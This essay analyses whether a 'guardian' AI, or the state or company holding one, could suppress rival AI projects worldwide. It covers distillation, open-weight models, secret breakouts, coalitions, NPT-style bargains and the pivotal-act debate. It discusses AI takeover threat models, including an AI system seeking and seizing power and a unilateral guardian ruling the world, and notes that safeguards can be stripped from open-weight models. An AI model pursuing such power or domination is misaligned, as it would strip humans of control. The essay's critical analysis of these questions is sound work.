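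The historical evidence for the theory is weak. Lebow and Valentino (2009) found in *Lost in transition* that power transitions are rare, mostly peaceful, and more often the result of wars than the cause. Richard Ned Lebow and Daniel Tompkins reported in the Washington Monthly (2016) that none of 94 wars since 1648 was a power-transition war. That count depends on how Lebow classified each war. He and Tompkins attributed the outbreak of war in 1914 to leaders who wrongly expected other powers to stay out, whereas Fearon thinks fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war.

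Lebow and Tompkins also argue that no dominant power since 1648 has been able to impose its preferences on the others, and that the orders that followed great wars were negotiated. If they are right, a guardian that imposed its ban on every other great power would have no modern precedent.

### Catching up by imitation

Followers can save a lot of time by copying the leader. In AI, a cheap way to do this is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750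 examples to train an Alibaba model.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The agencies alleged that the Chinese government probably knew (ABC News, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance. China's commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, accused Washington of wanting a monopoly over computing power, and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Prominent American developers also borrow from Chinese companies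 by building products on their models (Hsiao, 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*).

It is unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official quoted by AsiaOne said Washington considers it the main reason, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips, so it works better for catching up than for overtaking. That still leaves a guardian with a problem, because a rival that stays two years behind reaches a dangerous level two years after the leader does.

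The more widely a guardian shared the benefits of its AI, the more rivals could learn from it. To limit this, the guardian could refuse outsiders access to its most capable models, or check who its customers are and watch for suspicious questions. Monitoring would stop bulk copying more easily than small-scale copying, because fifty accounts asking a hundred questions each could collect 5,000 answers and look like ordinary users. Refusing access would work better, but people would lose further benefits on top of those they already go without under the ban.

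### Downloadable models and their customers

Challengers can also gain users among the leader's own companies. Chinese developers publish many of their models as open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China found that American businesses increasingly use these models because they are cheap, adaptable and almost as good as the best American ones. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses Chinese models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Both companies run the models without paying the developers, so an enforcer could not trace the models through payments.

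The report's chairmen compare US companies' use of Chinese AI models to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace. AI models may be harder to remove, because users can rename them and build them into other products. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model would take six months, although it could replace most of the others more easily. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and to build American models that companies can download instead.

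Some of these models are also becoming dangerous. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as an unreleased American model. Five months earlier, the American model's maker had considered it too dangerous to release. Anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's published model for a few thousand dollars. The chairmen have a political interest in stressing the Chinese threat, but the finding is specific evidence that when one leading company withholds a model, it may delay others by only a few months.

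A guardian could ban such models and search company servers for them. This would disrupt businesses that have done nothing wrong and give them a reason to lobby against the ban or evade it. A free substitute would reduce their resistance, but anyone could modify the substitute too.

### Working in secret

A challenger may find it easier to hide its intentions than its chips. Duan argues in *Power transition in process* (2025) that dominant powers often fail to stop challengers partly because a rising power may accommodate them early on, which makes it hard to recognise as a threat. Layne describes a similar strategy, economic prebalancing, in which states first close the economic and technological gap and build up arms later. Under a guardian, a patient state could obey every rule while training engineers and building power stations and ordinary data centres.

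A state could then break out by finishing a large training run before the guardian stopped it. In the earlier estimates, 100,000 H100 chips can complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about twelve days. If the guardian needed thirty days to notice a violation, confirm it and act, a state could finish that run with about 40,000 chips. The guardian would therefore have to keep every civilian data centre below that size, respond much faster, or install devices that could stop the chips remotely. Each of these would extend its control over states that had broken no rule. Judging which states meant harm would be difficult, because a state planning a breakout would try to look harmless.

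### Forming a coalition

States that could together resist a guardian may each be afraid to act first. Layne reports the argument that a coalition needs a "magnet", a state strong enough to protect the others while the coalition forms. If there is no magnet, the hegemon can single out and punish the first state to resist.

Suppose that four states could overthrow a guardian together, but no three of them could. Each would gain 5 if they succeeded and lose 10 if it moved and any of the others did not. A state should therefore move only if it thinks success is more than two-thirds likely. If it treats its partners' decisions as independent, it has to be about 87 percent sure of each one, since 0.87 × 0.87 × 0.87 is roughly two-thirds. A guardian could prevent this coalition by making one member slightly unreliable, perhaps with a favourable deal. But if the deal allowed a large state to keep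 advanced AI, it might give the other states the strong partner they had lacked.

Allies can help each other build AI as well as help each other fight. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, three equal partners who pool their chips gain about as much as one of them would by waiting a year. Making up three years would take 27 equal partners. A coalition could therefore overcome a short lead fairly easily but not a long one, unless its members also shared better methods.

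### Soft balancing

States can obstruct a hegemon without threatening war through soft balancing, which uses diplomacy, international law and institutions to constrain it and make its actions look illegitimate. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 even though France, Germany and Russia had opposed it at the United Nations and Turkey's parliament had refused to let American troops cross Turkish territory. Simms (2011), in *Introduction*, recounts that attempts to combine against the United States in those years achieved little.

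Delay could hurt a guardian much more than it hurt the American army. By estimates for the draft treaty, 1,000 H100s would exceed its main training limit in about twelve days. A government that argued over inspectors' visas for a month would give a hidden project of that size time to do so twice. The guardian could treat obstruction as proof of guilt and force its way in, but governments obstruct inspections for many innocent reasons, such as pride and military secrecy. Each forced entry would also make the next government less willing to help.

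Friendly states could be just as troublesome. States that do not fear an attack sometimes build up their forces anyway so that they can act independently of the hegemon, which Layne calls "leash-slipping". In AI, the Netherlands and Taiwan have unusual leverage through ASML and TSMC. A holder that depended on them could hardly threaten them as it might threaten a weak enemy. It could build its own factories, but this would take years, and its allies would see that it expected to need them less before long.

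### Refusal by employees and citizens

The people who build a guardian have the most direct power to stop it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. In 2018, thousands of Google employees petitioned against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. The effect did not last, because other companies took over the work and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Employees can quickly change a company's course when it cannot replace them, but they have much less power over its competitors.

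Wider refusal can bring down governments. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that mainly non-violent ones succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for violent ones. They argue that non-violent campaigns attract more people and are more likely to persuade soldiers and officials to change sides. If a guardian ran on robots and copies of itself, there would be few soldiers or officials to persuade. Citizens could still cut power lines or damage data centres, but those tactics are closer to those of the violent campaigns, which failed more often.

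To protect a guardian from staff who refuse to cooperate, its builders could pay employees well, monitor them closely and automate their work. Close monitoring would drive away some of the best people. Heavy automation would remove those most likely to notice that the system had gone wrong, and would also make it easier for disloyal insiders to seize control. Employee resistance is therefore most effective before the guardian is finished, when its builders still need the people who object.

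### Does speed decide the outcome?

If an existing hegemon is harder to oppose than a rising one, the outcome may depend on whether an aspiring hegemon becomes secure before its rivals combine. Suppose that one state has 30 percent of the world's relevant power and its rivals together have 70. If its power grows 10 percent a year while theirs stays level, it will outweigh them all in almost nine years. At 50 percent a year, it will take about two. Rivals who need three years to negotiate and prepare an alliance would stop the state in the first case but be too late in the second.

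Napoleonic France fits this claim fairly well. Napoleon beat Austria and Russia at Austerlitz in 1805 before Prussia had joined them, and in 1806 he destroyed the main Prussian army before Russian help arrived. But these quick victories did not make him secure, because Britain remained out of reach behind its navy and helped pay for one coalition after another.

Napoleon tried to ruin Britain by banning its trade with the rest of Europe. Smuggling was widespread, and enforcing the ban helped draw him into Portugal and then Spain, where a revolt tied down hundreds of thousands of his troops. Russia stopped cooperating at the end of 1810. He invaded it in 1812 and lost most of his army, and the following year Prussia and Austria joined Britain and Russia against him. One rival he could not reach was enough to keep the resistance going, and his attempt to enforce the ban helped unite the others.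 A nuclear-armed state that refused inspections might play the same role against a guardian as Britain did against Napoleon.

The ancient Chinese state of Qin fits the claim less well. It rose over more than a century after reforms in the 350s BC, so its rivals had plenty of time to combine. They formed several alliances, but Qin broke them up with bribes, threats and separate deals, then conquered the last six rival states between 230 and 221 BC. Qin did not need speed because its opponents couldn't stay united. But defeating every other state did not protect it from its own subjects. Conscripts began a rebellion in 209 BC, and the dynasty fell within fifteen years of the conquest.

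Speed is one of several ways to prevent opponents from combining. Advanced AI could make speed much more important if a lead grew large within months. Current leads are too short and too easy to copy for that, and a sudden advance would also give rivals a reason to attack before the guardian became secure.

### Resistance that cannot win but can still succeed

A sufficiently capable guardian could defeat most secret projects and break up most coalitions. Obstruction, strikes and small wars, by contrast, rarely threaten a ruler's position directly, but they make it harder to maintain. The Taliban never came close to matching the American army, but the United States left Afghanistan in 2021 after almost twenty years of war. Monteiro expects something similar of dominant powers generally, since the accumulated burden of wars may create opposition at home and push them towards withdrawal.

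A holder that withdrew from a country would lose more than the United States did when it left Afghanistan. The United States could keep its alliances in Europe and Asia, but if the holder stopped enforcing its ban in one large country, anyone could build the forbidden AI there. Resisters would therefore need to succeed in only one such country. As long as the holder feared for its own survival, it would do almost anything to prevent this. If its leaders or voters began to doubt the danger, they might suddenly decide that resistance they had endured for years was no longer worth suppressing.

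If nobody commanded the guardian, resisters could not exhaust it in this way, because it would have no voters and no other use for its resources. They might still influence Goertzel's Nanny, which would be inhibited from doing things that a large majority of people oppose. But if a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, found its rule intolerable and everyone else accepted it, the Nanny would have no comparable reason to stop.

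## Winning compliance through bargains and self-restraint

A guardian could weaken this resistance by giving people reasons to accept its ban. Dominant states have often sought acceptance even when they could have used force, partly because force is expensive.

### Three reasons to obey

Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999) distinguishes three reasons why a state might follow a rule: fear of punishment (coercion), expected gain (self-interest) and the belief that it ought to obey (legitimacy). Legitimacy in this sense depends on what the state believes, not on whether the ruler has a right to rule.

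Coercion, self-interest and legitimacy require different amounts of resources from a ruler. A ruler that depends on coercion needs heavy surveillance, because its subjects break the rules when they think nobody is looking. Each use of force also causes resentment, which makes them less likely to comply willingly next time. Self-interested subjects need less watching, but they keep reconsidering and will leave as soon as something else benefits them more. Legitimacy takes more resources at first and fewer later, because people who have come to see a rule as right follow it out of habit. A ruler that starts with coercion can still end up with legitimacy, as Hurd thinks perhaps all modern liberal democracies did.

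Suppose that policing one reluctant state costs a guardian 10 a year. Winning that state's acceptance costs 20 a year for five years, mostly in concessions, and 4 a year afterwards. Acceptance therefore costs 50 more than policing over the first five years and then saves 6 a year, so it pays for itself after about thirteen years. That would suit a guardian with a 200-year term, but not a holder that plans a single pivotal act. A guardian that is better at coercion also has less practical reason to seek consent. If AI surveillance cut the cost of policing to 5 a year, acceptance would take eighty years to pay for itself, and if policing cost less than 4, it never would.

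### Why a leader might bind itself

John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) examines what the winners of great wars did with their power, mainly after 1815, 1919 and 1945. A winner can dominate the others, go home, or use its temporary advantage to build a lasting order. To build one, it accepts limits on how it uses its power, and weaker states agree to take part in return. The winner gives up some immediate gains for an order that will still suit it when it is weaker. Institutions make the deal believable because they reduce what a state can gain from being strong at any given moment.

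Ikenberry's best example is the United States after 1945. Harvard Magazine's *Self-Binding* (2004) recounts that American leaders, remembering the economic disasters between the wars, chose to work through multilateral policies instead of turning inward again. They gave allies a voice in NATO and votes in the International Monetary Fund, though the United States kept the largest share. Ikenberry adds that American democracy helped, because allied governments could follow debates in Washington and lobby there.

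Ikenberry argues that a leading state accepts limits on its power because it expects to decline. That reason for restraint is weaker for whoever controls a guardian AI than it was for the United States, because a controller that expected to stay dominant forever would have no decline to prepare for. Its strongest motive for accepting limits would come earlier, while rivals could still stop it.

David Lake describes authority as an exchange in which a ruler supplies an order that its subjects value, and they obey the commands needed to maintain it. He contrasts this with domination and observes that great powers have usually mixed the two. In *Escape from the State of Nature* (2007), he found that states in a hierarchical relationship with a dominant power spend significantly less of their GDP on defence than other states. He concludes that they appear to trade some sovereignty for protection.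 The finding fits his theory, but a subordinate state might also spend less because its protector discouraged it from rearming.

If Lake is right, a guardian's authority would cover only the commands that prevent catastrophe. States that accepted a ban on superintelligence as a fair exchange for survival would not have that reason to accept limits on medical AI, and the guardian would need a new bargain each time it extended the ban.

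Relying on authority also gives others some control over the leader. Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, argues that a dominant state has to legitimate its power to use it well. Only others can grant legitimacy, so seeking it gives them some of the leader's power. Institutions then develop rules and powers of their own that the leader struggles to control. The leader is tempted to praise the rules while breaking them. Finnemore thinks that unrestrained hypocrisy undermines the leader's authority, although a little can help it reconcile ideals with interests. A holder that banned advanced AI for everyone else while selling its own would look hypocritical from the start. It could much more easily defend an exemption for AI it uses for enforcement than for AI it sells.

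### Did the bargains rest on force?

Realists such as Randall Schweller doubt that institutions restrained the United States very much, and think its allies stayed close largely because they feared the Soviet Union. American troops were occupying West Germany and Japan while those countries wrote their new constitutions. In 1971, President Nixon found it inconvenient to keep exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold and stopped without consulting them, although this exchange was a central promise of the Bretton Woods system.

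Lake's later work also complicates the idea of consent. Lake argues in *Indirect Rule* that the dominant state usually strikes its bargain with an allied group inside the weaker state. The group adopts the policies the dominant state wants in exchange for support. In *How to Run an Empire*, Lake (2020) compares Adolfo Díaz, a president of Nicaragua who relied on American marines, with Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor. The United States worked through local allies in both countries. When the allied group is small, Lake expects autocratic rule that the population regards as illegitimate. A guardian could face the same problem if a dictator accepted its ban on rival AI projects in exchange for AI that kept him in power, since his agreement would not be evidence of what his citizens wanted.

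Still, force does not fully explain compliance. When France left NATO's military command in 1966 and told American troops to go, they went. Soviet troops invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 when those countries tried to loosen Moscow's control. American leadership survived while Soviet leadership collapsed, although their economies were also a large part of the reason. The United States could let France leave the command because NATO worked without it. A guardian could not let a large state leave its ban on rival AI projects, so it would lack one of the most convincing ways to show that others had joined freely.

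### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a few states to keep nuclear weapons while all the other members renounce them. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, and about 190 states have joined. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

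| Promise | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Not to build or acquire nuclear weapons | Everyone except the five | Nearly all have kept it |
| To accept inspection of nuclear material | Everyone except the five | Most comply, but Iraq, Libya and a few others hid work |
| To share civilian nuclear technology | All members, in practice the suppliers | Many states have reactors, but suppliers guard the technology for making bomb material |
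| To negotiate in good faith towards disarmament | All members, in practice the five | The world's warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, but all five states kept their arsenals |

The disarmament promise has caused the most anger. Most of the reductions in nuclear arsenals came from agreements between Washington and Moscow, and the last treaty limiting their arsenals expired in February 2026. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

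The states without nuclear weapons once had a way to press for more concessions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty ran for 25 years, so its members had to decide in 1995 whether to renew it. They extended it indefinitely, and in return the five nuclear powers in the treaty promised, among other things, to complete a ban on nuclear tests. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but the American Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. After the 1995 extension, the other members could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse. States bargaining with a guardian would do better to keep an expiry date, provided the guardian could not ignore it.

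India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In 2008 the main supplier states exempted India from their export restrictions, giving it much of the civilian nuclear trade that other countries had renounced nuclear weapons to get. The exemption made strategic sense because India is a large market and a useful partner against China, but it is also a good example of the hypocrisy Finnemore warns about.

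Promises of security have a mixed record too. American protection helped persuade West Germany, Japan and South Korea to do without nuclear weapons. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of those warheads, so it may have given up less than people often suppose, but other governments have noticed what happened to it.

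### Why most states comply

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. The lower number may reflect the success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though many of its members never wanted a bomb or could not have built one. Hurd also warns that compliance alone does not reveal a state's motive, since states behave the same way whether they comply out of fear, self-interest or conviction.

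Researchers have tried to separate these explanations. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that treaty members were less likely than non-members to pursue a bomb, even after accounting for the fact that states with no interest in weapons are more likely to join. The treaty therefore probably has some effect of its own. Nicholas Miller found that American sanctions work mainly as a threat. Since the late 1970s, countries that depend on the United States have mostly avoided starting weapons programmes, and those that did start one had little to lose. Gene Gerzhoy showed that the United States used West Germany's dependence on American troops to restrain it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see the whole regime as a joint effort by the superpowers to restrain weaker states, including their own allies.

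Probably all three of Hurd's reasons matter and legitimacy did not account for most of the compliance. A guardian should therefore not expect a fair bargain alone to keep states compliant.

An AI guardian would face a harder task than the founders of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did. States could renounce nuclear weapons and still grow rich because the weapons earn nothing, whereas the AI that a guardian forbids might be very profitable. The treaty survived North Korea's departure, but one successful defector could ruin an AI ban. A state that distrusted Washington could turn to Moscow for protection, while a state that distrusted a single guardian would have no other protector.

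### What a guardian could offer

A guardian's holder could offer other states at least four things. The important question about each is whether the holder could take it back once nobody could resist.

| Offer | How the holder could break its promise | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| A share of AI's benefits | Cut off access or raise the price | Giving states their own chips and approved models |
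| Protection from attack | Refuse to help, or become the attacker | Leaving states with weapons that can deter the holder |
| Votes on how the guardian acts | Ignore the result | Building the guardian so that it cannot act without several members' approval |
| Inspection of the guardian itself | Expel the inspectors or show them a different system | Letting other states shut down its chips if inspections stop |

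In every row, the safeguard works by giving other states something valuable before the guardian is secure. Each safeguard also weakens the guardian. Chips in other countries could train a rival model, and a state that can deter the holder can also refuse its inspectors. Some benefits avoid this problem because nobody can withdraw them. If the holder published a cure for a disease, states could keep using it whatever happened later. But such a gift would give them no leverage over the holder, which would lose nothing by breaking its other promises.

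Inspection of the leader already exists on a small scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents, as bank supervisors sometimes do from inside banks. By November, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the company had begun working with such evaluators, and he wanted a law requiring every leading company to admit them. The evaluators are currently there by invitation, but other governments would want inspectors they had chosen themselves and the holder could not dismiss.

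### Sharing command

A single holder can act quickly, but others have to take its word for almost everything. In a joint project, several states would command the guardian together and could check one another. Suppose each state has a 10 percent chance of wanting to abuse the guardian in a given crisis, and a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing a necessary action. A single holder makes each mistake 10 percent of the time. If two states must both agree, the chance of abuse falls to 1 percent, but the chance of a wrongful refusal rises to 19 percent. If any three of five states can approve an action, both chances fall to about 0.9 percent.

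These figures assume the states judge independently, which allies rarely do. The states might also all want the same abuse, such as keeping the benefits of advanced AI from everyone outside the project. Rivals would check each other better than allies would, but they would find it harder to build anything together. MIRI's draft treaty, which requires American and Chinese consent for the main decisions, resembles the two-state case.

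Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) gives the best reasons to think that states could cooperate on AI without a guardian. Governments often fail to make agreements that would benefit them all because they lack information about each other and because bargaining takes a lot of time and effort. International institutions help by setting standards, monitoring behaviour and linking many agreements, so that a government that cheats on one risks its reputation in the others. Keohane argued that a hegemon makes such institutions easier to create, but that states can keep them going after it declines because maintaining institutions is easier than replacing them.

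The argument is strongest when nobody can win everything by cheating once. Suppose that keeping an agreement is worth 10 to a state, cheating successfully is worth 12, and being caught is worth 5. The state does better by complying if the chance of being caught is above 29 percent. If successful cheating would bring permanent dominance, worth 30, that chance must be above 80 percent. Fear of the technology lowers the required chance. A state that expects a 40 percent chance of being destroyed by its own superintelligence values undetected cheating at only 18, so a 62 percent chance of being caught is enough.

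Cooperation without a guardian therefore needs excellent monitoring, widespread fear of superintelligence, or some of both. States also have no AI institution to inherit from an earlier hegemon, so they would have to create one, which Keohane considers the hardest part. But a guardian that came to power by agreement would need much the same institutions, and states that built them might no longer need the guardian.

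### A coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and deny them to adversaries. Members would coordinate safety rules, spread AI's economic benefits, defend each other and reject AI-powered repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would gradually admit countries less similar to its existing members if they met its standards, and ideally the whole world would join.

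The coalition would try to keep outsiders behind, but it would not be a guardian, because no single system or command would forbid everyone else's projects. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter American export controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, and calls a lead a prerequisite for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states. The plan appeals to members' self-interest and puts pressure on outsiders. It could work well on countries that want chips and have no hope of making them. China already makes its own, though not yet as well, and would have good reason to see the coalition as an attempt to hold it back.

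The coalition would also write rules for countries that had no say in them. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, points out that an engineered disease or an uncontrollable AI would harm outsiders as much as members. He argues that inspectors need access to the places where the danger is, and that people are more likely to comply with rules they helped shape. He notes that Amodei's essay mentions developing countries only once, as recipients of benefits, although many are highly exposed to biological and cyber attacks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections, by contrast, covered rivals as well as friends. Ryan wants a United Nations process on verification and a body with broader support to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems.

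Ryan is right about verification, since a coalition cannot inspect a country it treats as an enemy. He is less convincing about speed. He acknowledges that ten years of talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, and he concludes that governments should start early. Starting early is sensible, but a broad body could easily be set up too late. A small group could begin sooner and give newcomers votes as they joined, though its founders might not want to give up control. Amodei's later plan is somewhat closer to Ryan's view, because its third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China.

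### Whom people trust

In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate the use of AI effectively. The figures are medians across those countries.

| Regulator | Median share who trust it |
|---|---|
| Their own country | 55% |
| European Union | 53% |
| United States | 37% |
| China | 27% |

People trusted the United States and China least, and these are the two states most likely to hold a guardian. They trusted the European Union much more, perhaps because it is known for its regulations and has no army to enforce them. Forbidding whole classes of AI is a much larger task than regulating chatbots, so support for an American or Chinese guardian could be even lower, though fear after a serious accident might raise it.

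The survey offers some support for joint control, since people trusted a group of states more than either superpower. But they trusted their own governments most, and a guardian would overrule those governments. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) complains that the rest of the world already has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed.

### One company slows down

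A leader can also limit itself without waiting for a bargain. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, whenever a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it to research more capable models.

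StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead.

The effect on the danger is much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay's length. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is so low partly because the company's other research continues. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to matter more, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps to it throughout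 the period when AI takes over that research. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. All these figures are model-based forecasts, so their order of magnitude is more useful than the exact numbers.

Even if the leader stopped completely, it would gain no more time than its lead over its rivals. To gain more, it has to change what they do.

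Amodei thinks companies can win some compliance by example. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company adopts a responsible practice, attracts recruits because of it, and so leads competitors to copy it. There is some evidence that companies respond to such pressure. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently paused training, after more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build a way to slow development. But Fortune also described the two companies as trying not to slow so much that customers would leave. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time.

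The delay gives a foreign government only weak evidence of how a dominant AI power would behave. A company that wanted to dominate might also accept a six-week delay to protect its next model from theft. Anthropic can end the delay at any time, and no other country has a say. Outside evaluators could at least confirm that the company did what it announced, which would make its next promise easier to believe.

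Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many more years than the American lead allows, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. They disagree mainly about how China would respond. A pause with an expiry date would test this with limited downside, although a few months of Chinese silence could mean either refusal or slow negotiation.

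## Whether anyone could have the right to hold this power

States might comply with a guardian out of fear, self-interest or conviction, but their compliance would not show that anyone has the right to hold so much power. Supporters of a guardian usually argue that an emergency would justify it, and few claim a general right to command the world.

### The emergency argument

In its simplest form, the argument has three premises:

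1. If nobody restrains rival AI projects, one of them will probably cause a catastrophe.
2. Only suppression by a single party can prevent this.
3. Preventing such a catastrophe justifies the use of force.

If all three hold, that party may forcibly stop the others.

Premise 1 depends on several claims all being true. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe by seeking power. The argument has four steps: AI systems would seek power, they could obtain it, the result would be catastrophic, and people would build and deploy such systems anyway. If each step has a 90 percent chance, given the ones before it, the probability of catastrophe is about 66 percent. It falls to 41 percent if each step has an 80 percent chance, and to 6 percent if each has a 50 percent chance. Calling catastrophe probable on this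 argument therefore requires great confidence in every step, although other dangers, such as deliberate misuse, would add to the total risk.

Supporters can argue from a weaker premise, because even a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is terrible. But that makes premise 3 harder to defend, since nine times out of ten the guardian would use force against people who were never going to cause a catastrophe.

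It also matters who decides what counts as a catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that the dominant approach to studying existential risk defines that risk as the loss of very large amounts of value instead of as human extinction, and that this approach does not represent most people's values. Under such a definition, failing to settle other planets might be an emergency, and few people would accept that as a reason to attack a laboratory. The objection is much weaker when the threat is to kill everyone, which is wrong under almost any set of values.

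Premise 2 is doubtful because several states could do the job together, as in MIRI's draft treaty. The guardian's own conduct could, however, make the premise true. A company that spent years preparing to act alone might find that nobody trusted it enough to cooperate. It might then be the only party able to act, but it would have a weaker excuse, much as someone who provokes a fight has a weaker claim to self-defence.

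International lawyers have long argued over premise 3. In December 1837, British forces crossed into American territory and burned the *Caroline*, a steamship that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later insisted that such self-defence requires a necessity that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". An AI that was already escaping might meet Webster's test, but a laboratory that might build something dangerous in two years would not. Supporters of a guardian can reply that the last chance to prevent a disaster may come long before the disaster, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once it has spread. That is reasonable, but states have used the same reasoning to defend preventive wars, often mistakenly.

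Even if all three premises are true, they justify only a one-time intervention, not ongoing rule. A passer-by may break down a door to put out a fire, but that doesn't give him the right to live in the house. A guardian would have to stay in power for decades, and the emergency argument doesn't explain why everyone else should keep obeying the guardian for that long.

### Critch's reply

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022) argues against the idea that the first company with safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) should shut down all its competitors by force. AGI means AI about as capable as a person across most intellectual work. Critch had heard the idea from dozens of people, at least a dozen of them serious. He accepts that AGI could cause extinction, and that one of the other projects will probably cause it eventually if the world lets them continue.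 But he denies that the company should therefore destroy its competitors' hardware.

Critch's main reason is that the company does not have to do everything itself. Before it reaches AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate AI. Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulse devices, but he doesn't want AGI companies to plan this.

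He also thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company that intends to attack its competitors needs staff who will tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world, and such people will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions or, as the team grows, with each other. Employees who leave will talk about the plan, and competitors will then fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they will race harder and take more risks. This criticism applies most directly to a company. A government that openly prepared to enforce an agreed ban would cause less alarm, though its rivals might not believe that it would only enforce the ban.

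Commenters on Critch's post replied that supporters of a pivotal act are more pessimistic than he is about persuading anyone, not mistaken in their logic. Calling this a job for the United Nations does little good if the United Nations cannot be made to care, and one commenter complained that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Other critics point out that governments have never agreed to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though everyone understands what a plague is and there is less money in such research than in AI.

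The disagreement is largely about whether there is time to persuade governments first. Suppose that acting alone carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, from a war or from the company's own AI, while joint action by governments would carry 5 percent. Suppose also that the company has a 30 percent chance of persuading governments within a year, and will act alone at the end of the year if it fails. Trying persuasion first lowers its average risk from 20 to 15.5 percent, so waiting is worthwhile if rivals have less than about a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe during that year. A company with a lead of only a few weeks may not have a year, so it has good reason to start persuading people early.

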